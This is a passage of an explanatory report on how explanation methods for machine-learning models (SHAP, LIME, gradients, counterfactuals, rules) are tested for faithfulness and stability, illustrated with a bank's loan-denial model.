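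Even in a simulation, the analyst has to decide whether the right answer describes the process that generated the data or the model trained on it. Suppose default depends on an applicant's savings, but the file contains only today's balance and spending since payday, where the balance equals savings minus that spending. Spending is unrelated to default, but the best model still uses it, because adding it to the balance recovers the savings figure.

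Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call a feature a suppressor variable if it improves predictions without being associated with the outcome itself. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to suppressors, as can pixel flipping, a faithfulness test based on removing features. They argue that an attribution method should give importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome, at least if people will use it to diagnose models, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions.

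An attribution to spending can still be accurate about the model's formula. If a clerk mistypes the spending figure, the score changes, so an officer looking for wrong entries needs to see that attribution. The same attribution would mislead someone who wants to know what predicts default. These two users need different answer keys, and a method that does well on one may do badly on the other. *Scrutinizing XAI* acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much this matters in practice, and the effect probably varies between domains.

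Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a related problem in image models. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version, on half of the images in another, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the uneven version learned to use the watermark as a clue. These networks scored a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph 92% of the time on test images with the same imbalance, but 79% of the time on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

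Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark whichever version of the data the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area. Whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge-detection filter that does not use the model.

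Some of the importance the maps gave the watermark may have been accurate, because networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on watermarked images. But the maps hardly distinguished the networks that had learned the shortcut from those that hadn't. For the hospital's developer, a highlighted patch of scanner lettering is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the lettering. The developer still needs to test the model with the lettering covered, and could compare the map with one from a model trained on images without lettering.

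### Scrambling the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) presents a test to catch explanation methods that, like an edge filter, give much the same picture whatever the model has learned. The tester makes a saliency map for an image, replaces some or all of the network's weights with random values, and makes a second map for the same image. The tester can randomise the whole network, work through it layer by layer while keeping the earlier changes, or randomise a single layer while the others keep their learned weights. The network has then lost some or all of what it learned, so the map should change. The tester measures how similar the two maps are, for instance by the correlation between their pixel rankings. A companion test compares the original maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

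Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on their way back through the network. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), it and the related Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Both methods had done well on other metrics, so their failure also counts against those metrics.

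*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made this verdict less certain by showing that the result depends on the images. If each image contains a single object on a plain background, any reasonable map will highlight that object, so maps from a trained and a scrambled network may look alike. The paper therefore uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a scrambled network. Both Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients passed this revised test, so the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

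*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the test result also depends on how the tester randomizes the weights. With integrated gradients on one image network, the rank correlation fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. The paper suggests that random weights may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a low correlation may partly reflect noise.

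A method that returned random numbers would pass this test, because its two maps would have nothing in common. Passing is therefore at best necessary, not sufficient. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which still uses the test, takes the low similarity of its maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and maps that depend on the weights can still mark the wrong regions.

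### Comparing real explanations with random ones

Random explanations can be used to test metrics. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Since nobody knows for certain which explanation is more faithful, they pair one from an established method with one that assigns a random number to every word, and assume that the first is very likely to be more faithful.

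They built 8,000 such pairs for each of three text datasets and two models, BERT (a pretrained language model) and a smaller convolutional network. The table gives the average diagnosticity across the datasets and how many times the tester has to run the model for each text.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
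| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: correlation of importance with probability as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with probability as words leave | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word flips the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

A metric that chose at random between the two explanations would score 50%. The 8.1% at the bottom mostly reflects ties, which don't count as successes, rather than wrong choices. Removing a single word seldom flips a prediction, so both explanations usually get the same score. The other flip metric can fail when the model predicts the same class for an empty text as for the original, because removing words may then never flip the prediction, however good the explanation is.

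Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which combine high diagnosticity with few model runs. Speed is the main reason to prefer these two to the slower metrics, because some of the differences in diagnosticity are small. Chan and colleagues prove that if each assumed ranking has at most probability ε of being wrong, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true one. If ε were 5%, the true diagnosticity of comprehensiveness on BERT could be anywhere from about 72% to 82%, a range that includes the measured values for sufficiency and monotonicity. Nobody can measure ε without already having a reliable test of faithfulness.

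Zhao and Aletras's similar comparison, described earlier, gave much lower figures for the ordinary versions of both metrics. They used different datasets and methods, and their treatment of negative values could produce more ties. A published diagnosticity figure therefore can't replace testing the analyst's exact formula on their own data.

Beating random numbers is also a low standard, because a metric may separate a sensible explanation from noise but be unable to rank two sensible ones. The analyst can make the control harder by replacing an applicant's explanation with one computed for someone else, or with one computed from a copy of the model with scrambled weights. These explanations look normal but come from the wrong source, so a good metric should usually score them below the real one.

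### Consistency across inputs

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2019) test whether a metric ranks explanation methods consistently from image to image. They use Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing that measures agreement between raters, and treat each image as a rater of the methods. Alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between images and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. When alpha is low, the ranking for a new image is hard to predict. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) reports that Tomsett and colleagues found significant inconsistencies in the rankings. It proposes changing how models are trained to make the rankings more consistent, but this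 would help the bank only if it trained its own model that way.

A low alpha doesn't necessarily make an average ranking unreliable. Suppose a metric scores SHAP above LIME for 75% of 400 denials. Two randomly chosen denials give different rankings about 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is about 1 − 0.375/0.5 = 0.25. The 95% confidence interval for the 75% figure is about 71% to 79%, so there is little doubt about which method usually scores higher. The analyst could therefore choose SHAP for the whole portfolio, but couldn't assume that it gives the better explanation for a particular applicant.

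*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses correlations to check whether the images that score well under one explanation method also score well under the others. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) correlates the metrics with one another, which helps to identify redundant ones. A metric can pass all these checks and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a metric that always favoured the explanation with the fewest highlighted pixels would be very consistent but would not measure faithfulness.

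Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, address part of this weakness with MetaQuantus, which tests how a metric responds to minor and severe disturbances of the model or input. A minor disturbance should leave the metric's scores almost unchanged, while a severe one should clearly change them. A metric that always returned 0.5 would pass the first check and fail the second. Neither check requires knowing the true explanation, but the tester has to decide what counts as minor. For example, a £10 change in income is negligible for most applicants but could reverse the decision for someone exactly on the threshold.

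### When the metric repeats the explanation method

A metric can pass these checks and still unfairly favor one explanation method. Word omission, one of the methods in Chan and colleagues' study, removes each word in turn and records how much the predicted class's probability falls. Comprehensiveness measures the same fall when the rationale is a single word. No other method can score higher than word omission on one-word rationales, because word omission ranks first the word whose removal causes the largest fall. Chan and colleagues used word omission to produce some of their "real" explanations, so this overlap may account for part of comprehensiveness's high diagnosticity.

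*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) describes such evaluations as measuring how similar a metric is to an explanation method. Its example is LIME, which resembles metrics that alter features in order of importance. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, in which researchers compare a fast approximation of Shapley values with the full calculation. This is a good check on the approximation, but it doesn't test whether Shapley values are the right answer.

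A circular test can still catch programming errors, and a good score is justified when a method directly measures what the user wants to know. But that score isn't evidence that the method is better in general. Changing the test slightly can show how far the advantage extends. In the three-feature model, removing one feature at a time gives the same attributions as the gradients. These had a perfect infidelity score for single removals but did worse than the Shapley values when features were removed in pairs.

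### How settings and data types affect the result

Velmurugan and colleagues reviewed 65 studies that evaluated explanations of models for tabular data, such as the bank's loan files. Many of the methods came from work on images and text. Comparing explanations with a transparent model gives a clear answer, but an organisation with a transparent model hardly needs a separate explanation method. The practical option is to use tests that alter the input, but the reviewers found evidence that the size and type of the alteration affect the results. They warn that a score may reflect the evaluation procedure more than the quality of the explanation.

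The bank's scoring rule shows how this can happen. If the tester raises each entry by 10%, our applicant's income changes the score by 3 points and debts change it by 2, so an explanation that ranks income first looks better. If the tester raises each entry by £1,000, income changes the score by 1 point and debts by 2, so an explanation that ranks debts first looks better. Both tests describe the model correctly. Such choices are hard to avoid with tabular data, because a file mixes amounts, dates and categories. Employment status can't be raised by 10%, so the tester has to swap one category for another, which may be a much larger change than the one made to income. For data with only one variable recorded over time, Velmurugan and colleagues consider it unclear how a test that alters individual features would work.

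The choice of baseline also affects the scores, as it did for the bank's applicant. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) gives a simulated example in which one feature has an average value of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. Integrated gradients should give this feature about 2 points on average if the baseline is zero, but close to 0 if the baseline is the feature's average.

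### A minimal protocol

If the bank is comparing LIME with SHAP on 400 past denials, the following five steps would expose most of these problems with modest effort.

1. **Add a random explanation as a control.** The analyst generates several random attributions for each denial and averages their scores. If a metric doesn't clearly score LIME or SHAP above this control, it can't help to choose between them. An explanation borrowed from another applicant makes a harder control.
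2. **Use several metrics of different kinds.** One should measure the rise in the score when the listed entries change, and another should compare the attributions with the actual score changes. The analyst names the metric that best fits the officers' task before seeing any results, and includes at least one that doesn't repeat either method's own calculation.
3. **Vary the baseline values.** The analyst repeats the tests with the average applicant, applicants who narrowly passed and a sample of real files. Each time, the explanations and the metrics should use the same baseline. A further run with mismatched baselines shows how much of a method's apparent error comes from the mismatch.
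4. **Give confidence intervals.** Both methods explain the same denials, so the analyst works with the difference between their scores for each one. If SHAP leads by an average of 1.2 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 8, the 95% interval is 0.4 to 2.0 with 400 denials. With only 100, it would be −0.4 to 2.8, and the analyst couldn't rule out that LIME is better.
5. **Report disagreements.** The report gives every combination of metric and baseline, including those that reverse the ranking. Disagreement is normal. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If SHAP matches the sizes of the score changes better but LIME more often finds the entry that reverses a denial, the analyst should report both results and not average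 them. Officers who see only a ranked list of entries to check would probably be better served by LIME.

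## How stable does an explanation need to be?

Suppose a loan officer opens the same denial twice, and the explanation ranks income first on Monday but debts first on Tuesday. Whether this is a fault depends on what changed. The method may have drawn different random samples, someone may have corrected an entry by a few pounds, the bank may have retrained its model, or the analyst may have switched from LIME to SHAP. Researchers use "stability" to mean consistency under any of these four changes, so a stability score means little unless the analyst knows what varied and what stayed fixed.

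| What changes | What stays the same | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| The method's random seed | Model, input and method | Average rank correlation between runs, and the spread of each attribution |
| The input, slightly | Model and method | Maximum sensitivity, average sensitivity or the local Lipschitz ratio |
| The trained model | Input and method | How often two features swap places in the ranking |
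| The explanation method | Model and input | Top-k agreement |

A useless explanation can score well on these measures. For example, the gradients of the bank's scoring rule are perfectly stable when the input changes, because they are the same for every applicant.

### Rerunning the method

To measure rerun stability, the analyst explains the same denial perhaps 20 times and averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two runs. With four features, swapping either the top two or the bottom two gives a correlation of 0.8. Only the first swap matters to an officer who checks the top feature, so the analyst should also count how often the runs agree on that feature.

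The amounts can vary too. Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*, calculate each feature's mean attribution over c runs, its standard deviation σ, and a 95% confidence interval of the mean ± 1.96σ/√c. The interval narrows as c grows, even if single runs still vary just as much. An officer sees one run, so σ is more relevant. Suppose income averages −10 points and debts −8, each with a standard deviation of 3. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, about 32% of single runs will rank debts above income. Showing the average of ten runs reduces this to 7%, and the average of 25 runs to less than 1%.

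Whang and Stoyanovich (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that repeated SHAP runs on the same trained model and the same case gave substantially different explanations. The differences appeared across several datasets, models and sampling strategies, and persisted for high-confidence predictions. They judged whether a difference was large by comparing it with the disagreement between randomly generated explanations.

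*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), by contrast, reports perfect stability for SHAP on two datasets, where its attributions hardly varied between runs. The two results are compatible because only some versions of SHAP sample from the possible combinations of present and absent features. A model with seven features has only 128 combinations, so software can evaluate them all. With sixty features there are more than a billion billion, so a general-purpose version has to sample. The paper also found that its stability measure needed few runs for LIME and SHAP, although five runs gave a distorted result on one dataset.

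The bank could also fix the random seed. The officer would then see the same list every day, but another seed might have put a different entry first, so the order would be just as arbitrary.

### Changing the input slightly

Subhash and colleagues collect the main measures of how an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. In the formulas below, φ(x) is the explanation of input x, x′ is another input within a distance r of x, and the bars stand for the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares).

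- Maximum sensitivity is the largest value of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ for any x′ within r.
- Average sensitivity is the mean of the same quantity over randomly drawn x′.
- The local Lipschitz ratio is the largest value of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖.

Lower values mean greater stability. Maximum sensitivity depends only on the nearby input whose explanation changes most, which random sampling can miss. Average sensitivity is easier to estimate but can hide a rare, abrupt change. The Lipschitz ratio divides by the distance between the inputs, so it is high when a tiny change produces a very different explanation. It also depends on units, so recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds can change it greatly. Agarwal and colleagues' relative version uses proportional changes instead, but these are undefined when an original attribution is zero.

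### When stability conflicts with faithfulness

Suppose a lender receives risk scores u and v from two credit agencies and uses the higher one, so f = max(u, v). One applicant has scores of (0.51, 0.50) and another has (0.50, 0.51), so the output is 0.51 for both. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first applicant, because small changes in v don't affect the output, and (0, 1) for the second.

The inputs are about 0.014 apart and the gradients about 1.41 apart, so the Lipschitz ratio for this pair is 100. (Comparing the first applicant with the nearest points where v is higher would give a ratio of almost 200.) If r is the distance between the two applicants, the maximum sensitivity at the first applicant is 1.41. The average sensitivity is 0.28, because v is higher for only a fifth of the surrounding inputs.

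An explanation method could instead average the gradients over many nearby inputs and give both applicants roughly (0.5, 0.5). This explanation is stable across the pair, but it misstates the effect of every small change to a single score. The table shows what each explanation implies for the first applicant.

| Change | Actual effect on f | Implied by (1, 0) | Implied by (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
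| u rises by 0.005 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.0025 |
| v rises by 0.005 | 0 | 0 | +0.0025 |
| u falls by 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.055 |
| v rises by 0.11 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.055 |

The gradient is exactly right for the small changes, but the smoothed answer is closer for the large ones in the table. If either score is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.11, the smoothed answer has about half the infidelity of the gradient. A developer who wants to know which score currently determines the output should therefore use the gradient. The smoothed answer is more useful to an applicant deciding which agency's record to dispute, because even a large correction to u would lower the output only to 0.50. The explanation "the lender used the higher of two nearly equal scores" could avoid this conflict, because it is accurate and the same for both applicants.

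The gradient would wrongly count as unstable under some definitions of stability. Gawantka and colleagues quote one under which a slight change in the input may substantially change the explanation only if it also strongly changes the prediction. In this example the prediction is identical, but the explanation should change. They also say that a job applicant with 14 years in a post should get much the same explanation as one with 16. That is reasonable for most models, but not for one with a cut-off at 15 years.

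Subhash and colleagues note, however, that a network's raw gradients tend to be noisy and can change faster than the model's behaviour does. In such cases, averaging the explanations of nearby inputs can make them both more stable and more faithful. To check whether this applies, the analyst can run the model on the changed inputs and see whether the features' effects really differ between neighbours.

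### Retraining the model

Many models can be about equally accurate on the same data, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that such models often produce conflicting attributions. In one experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds gave inconsistent rankings for 102 pairs of features (23% of all pairs). For the worst pair, the order flipped about half the time.

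The paper's full title says that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. For example, if b and c always match in the training data for the three-feature model used earlier, one training run may produce 2a + 4b and the next 2a + 4c. A faithful ranking puts b above c for the first model and c above b for the second, so it isn't stable. A ranking that treats b and c as tied is stable, but it is incomplete because it doesn't show which of the two each model uses.

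The tester has to separate this effect from other sources of variation. When each of the 50 models also had a different test set, the share of unstable pairs rose to 37%. The explanation method can also add noise. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression, so any variation must come from the models, whereas LIME adds sampling noise. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) concludes that researchers still don't understand well how the different sources of randomness in training affect how much explanations agree.

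How stable an explanation must be across retraining depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the world. A bank that retrains its model can reasonably give a returning applicant a new reason, because a new model made the decision. A researcher studying why people default has more reason to worry if the main factor changes with the random seed. This fits the experts' view, who rated stability highly for learning about a domain.

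### Switching to another method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all ignored differences in the sizes of attributions, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They looked for differences in the top features and in those features' order and signs.

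Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Suppose LIME's top features for a denial are, in order, income, debts and a change of address, while SHAP's are debts, income and length of credit history. With k = 3, feature agreement is two-thirds and rank agreement is 0. With k = 2, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is still 0.

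One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on tabular data, text and images. It used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation between runs accounts for little of the disagreement among the methods.

- On data about defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants when explaining a neural network.
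- On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.
- On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when both scored whole regions, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Such figures need a comparison with chance. The data on defendants had seven features, and Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for their main comparison. Two random lists of five features out of seven share 71% of their entries on average and always share at least 60%. A feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance on that dataset but well above chance for the top five of sixty features.

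Koenen and Wright argue that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different effects or use different baseline values, rather than because some explanations are worse. The results for tabular data fit this account. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Both measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with the product of gradient and feature value. Both are meant to divide the output among the features. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

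Practitioners had no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations that disagreed. When one of the pair came from KernelSHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. The most common reasons for a choice were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. These numbers are small, so they are only a rough guide to the profession. Choosing by intuition is still a poor strategy, because it favors explanations that merely seem plausible.

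An analyst comparing the two bankruptcy explanations should first check whether the methods use the same baseline and measure the same kind of effect. If they do, the analyst should then run the model without the bankruptcy entry and see which way the score moves.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

When explanation methods disagree, the explainer can choose which explanation to give. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. The bank and its officers both want to catch mistaken denials, so their setting is mostly cooperative. But a rejected applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, which gives the bank a reason to prefer one that is hard to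 contest.

Bordt and colleagues identify several choices that can change an explanation without any obvious misconduct:

- **The method and its settings.** Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and the same model.
- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
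- **The reference data.** In an artificial example with two population groups, nearly all of the attribution moved from one feature to another when the reference data included both groups instead of one.

Each choice may be defensible, so an outsider would struggle to show that the bank had picked it for convenience. Researchers have also shown that developers can deliberately build models whose explanations look harmless while the decisions depend on other factors.

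Bordt and colleagues conclude that an external examiner should test the model directly. The examiner must be allowed to run the model even to check whether an explanation relates to it. The examiner could then measure, for example, whether the model treats two groups differently, and would no longer need the bank's explanations.

This argument is strong for discrimination, which shows up across many decisions. It is weaker for applicants who want to know which entry in their file to check, because a test of the whole model wouldn't tell them. For these applicants, the bank could commit to a method, baseline and settings before seeing any cases, so that it couldn't choose a convenient explanation for each one. It could still commit to settings that generally hide a factor it would rather not disclose, so an examiner would also need to check the stated reasons by running the model directly.

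### What averaging costs

Averaging is a common remedy for instability, and its drawbacks depend on what goes into the average. Averaging reruns of the same method mostly just adds computing time, because every run estimates the same quantity. The explanation may also get longer, because if each LIME run keeps four features but not always the same four, the average will contain more than four.

Another way to reduce rerun noise in SHAP is to replace the full set of reference cases with a few typical ones. Whang and Stoyanovich found that this made runs more consistent, but the explanations could diverge from those based on the full data, which an analyst who checked only rerun stability would miss.

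Averaging over retrained models has a different drawback. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, averaging about 25 models reduced the variation in attributions on artificial data towards 1%. But suppose half of those models use 2a + 4b and half use 2a + 4c. The average gives b and c 2 points each, while in any one model, removing one of them lowers the score by 4 points and removing the other has no effect. The average would suit the researcher studying default, but a US lender has to report the factors scored by the model that made the decision.

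Decker and colleagues measured the effect of averaging over methods. They combined seven gradient-based methods on an image network, choosing the weights separately for each prediction. Lower is better in both columns of the table.

| Explanation | Change in explanation relative to change in input | Infidelity, with pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation (most stable single method) | 3.61 | 3.21 |
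| Integrated gradients (most faithful single method) | 7.69 | 3.14 |
| Plain average | 5.33 | 3.16 |
| Weights chosen for stability | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Weights chosen for faithfulness | 5.73 | 2.82 |
| Weights chosen for both | 3.62 | 2.83 |

Choosing the weights for both stability and faithfulness lost very little of either, but the plain average was slightly less faithful than integrated gradients alone. Guided Backpropagation's stability is a reason for caution, because the method failed the original weight-scrambling test, and a picture that depends little on the model may also change little.

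Choosing weights for stability reduced faithfulness more on another network with a different set of methods. Those weights gave an infidelity of 2.678, compared with 2.390 for weights chosen for faithfulness and 2.514 for weights chosen for both. They were also less faithful than SmoothGrad alone, one of the methods in the mixture, which scored 2.604. The best weights varied greatly between images. A bank using this approach should therefore recalculate the weights for each applicant when it tests stability, since two similar applicants might otherwise get different mixtures without anyone noticing.

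Developers can also change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. Agreement between two methods would then be weaker evidence that either is right, because developers trained the model to produce it.

### Setting a tolerance

The analyst can set a tolerance by working out which changes in an explanation would make the user act differently. An officer who checks only the top two entries is unaffected if the fifth and sixth swap places. When the explanation is rerun for the same denial, the top two should almost never change, since the applicant and the model are the same. The bank could average enough runs that repeating the whole procedure would change the top two for fewer than 1% of past denials.

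Some cases may remain unstable however many runs the bank does. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) propose withholding both the prediction and the explanation when the explanation's estimated quality, including its stability, is too low. The bank could set the threshold by how many cases people can handle without the AI. This keeps the workload manageable, but it doesn't show that the remaining explanations are stable enough. In simulated tests, Stradiotti and colleagues labelled the least stable 10% of explanations as unstable. Such a rule rejects the same share whether the explanations are generally good or bad, so the bank would still need a limit based on what misleads its officers.

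The analyst can look for pairs of similar applicants who would be told different reasons. Suppose our applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, has a sister who earns £31,000 and owes £10,600. The bank's scoring rule gives him 35 points and her 34.8, so the bank denies both. Compared with the average applicant, he loses 10 points for income and 8 for debts, while she loses 9 for income and 9.2 for debts. If the bank gave only one reason, it would tell him that his income was too low and her that her debts were too high.

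Both explanations are exactly right, and no attribution differs by more than 1.2 points between the two. If the bank required similar applicants to share the same top reason, it would reject a faithful method here. The problem is that the explanations present a near-tie as a clear ranking. The bank could treat entries within three points of each other as tied and list them together, which would give the siblings the same two reasons.

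If a pair still gets different reasons under that rule, the analyst can replace each listed entry with the average applicant's value in both files and rerun the model. Different reasons are justified if the replacements affect the two scores differently, for instance because the model has a cut-off between the two incomes. If the effects are nearly the same, the difference comes from the explanation method, not the model, and the pair counts against the tolerance.

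## How are counterfactual, rule-based and written explanations tested?

The methods the bank's analyst has compared so far mostly return a number for each feature in the file. Other methods might return an altered application that the bank's model would approve, a rule such as "debts above £8,000 lead to denial", or a paragraph written by a language model. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation need a number for every feature, so they don't apply to these explanations. The analyst can still run the bank's model on new inputs and check whether it behaves as the explanation implies.

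### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is valid if the model returns the desired output for the changed input. The analyst can check this by running the model once, but a method may fail to find any valid change. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) searched for counterfactuals for 2,108 test cases from datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The method they used found valid ones for only 991 (47%). Averages over the successes leave out the failures, so the analyst should also report how many cases get no explanation.

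| Property | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How large is the change? | Sum of the absolute changes, with all features on a common scale (lower is better) |
| Sparsity | How many entries change? | Number of changed features (lower is better) |
| Plausibility | Could the changed input be a real case? | Average distance to the five nearest training cases (lower is better), or the probability of the desired class under the model multiplied by its probability under a second model (higher is better) |
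| Actionability | Could the person make the change? | Comparison with a list of possible changes |

These properties can conflict. Suppose the bank's scoring rule also gives three points for each year of credit history beyond the fifth. Our applicant is 23 and has five years of history, so he still scores 35 and needs 15 more points. The analyst divides each change by the feature's range among the bank's applicants to put the changes on a common scale. The ranges are £100,000 for income, £30,000 for debts and 40 years for credit history.

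| Change | New score | Features changed | Distance | Could he make the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history from 5 to 10 years | 50 | 1 | 0.125 | No |
| Income from £30,000 to £45,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.15 | Perhaps, with a new job |
| Debts from £10,000 to £5,000 | 45 (not valid) | 1 | 0.17 | Yes, but the bank would still turn him down |
| Income to £39,000 and debts to £7,000 | 50 | 2 | 0.19 | Perhaps |
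| Debts from £10,000 to £2,500 | 50 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes, if he can repay £7,500 |

The nearest valid counterfactual is useless to him because he can't add five years to his credit history. It is also impossible, since he would have had to start borrowing at 13. The plausibility measures could easily miss this because age isn't one of the model's features. Plenty of older applicants have ten years of history, a £30,000 income and £10,000 of debts, so the changed file would look ordinary.

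The seven metrics Liedeker and colleagues computed matched users' ratings only weakly, and none measures actionability. Someone at the bank has to list which entries can change, in which direction and how quickly, so that the method can search only among those changes. An officer looking for outdated entries needs a different list, of entries that might be wrong. If an older applicant's file omits some early accounts, the change in credit history could be the most useful one to show.

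Completeness, another of the seven metrics, is the percentage of the top five features' total SHAP importance that comes from the features the counterfactual changes. If SHAP gives income a larger share than debts, a counterfactual that changes only debts scores lower than one that changes only income, even though either would get the applicant the loan. The metric measures agreement with SHAP, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault.

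If a method is supposed to return the *nearest* counterfactual, the analyst can also test whether it does. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that every closer input should then get the original decision, so the analyst can sample closer inputs and run the model on them. For example, if a method that keeps credit history fixed returned the debt repayment, at a distance of 0.25, the pay rise at 0.15 would show that it had missed a nearer change.

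### Rules and surrogate models

A rule such as "debts above £8,000 lead to denial" has two basic scores. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. Precision, which Dasgupta and colleagues call sufficiency, is the share of the cases it covers for which the model gives the stated output.

Suppose the model denied 400 of the bank's last 1,000 applicants. The rule "debts above £30,000 lead to denial" covers 20 applicants, all of them denied, so its precision is 100% and its coverage is 2%, but it applies to only 5% of the denials. The rule "debts above £8,000 lead to denial" covers 350 applicants, of whom the model denied 280. Its precision is lower, at 80%, but it applies to 70% of the denials. The first rule's precision is also uncertain, because 20 denials out of 20 are compatible with a true precision of about 86%.

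Dasgupta and colleagues give a real example using Anchors, a method that searches for a rule around one case and lets the user set a minimum precision. They explained a model's prediction that a farm worker in US census data earned no more than $50,000. With the minimum at 0.5, the rule applied to 7,438 test records with 95% precision. Raising the minimum to 0.95 produced a stricter rule with 98% precision, but it applied to only 1,690 records, less than a quarter as many. One of its conditions concerned the record's survey weight, which would mean little to the farm worker.

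A rule's precision should also be compared with how often the model makes the same decision overall. If a model denies 90% of all applicants, a rule that predicts denial with 92% precision is barely better than an officer guessing denial every time.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one. It is usually scored by agreement, the share of new cases where the two models give the same output. In a lending task, the analyst should compare the surrogate with the complex model's decisions, not with who repaid. If the complex model denies 40% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 60% agreement. Agreement can also be high overall even when the surrogate usually disagrees with the model about one group, such as the self-employed.

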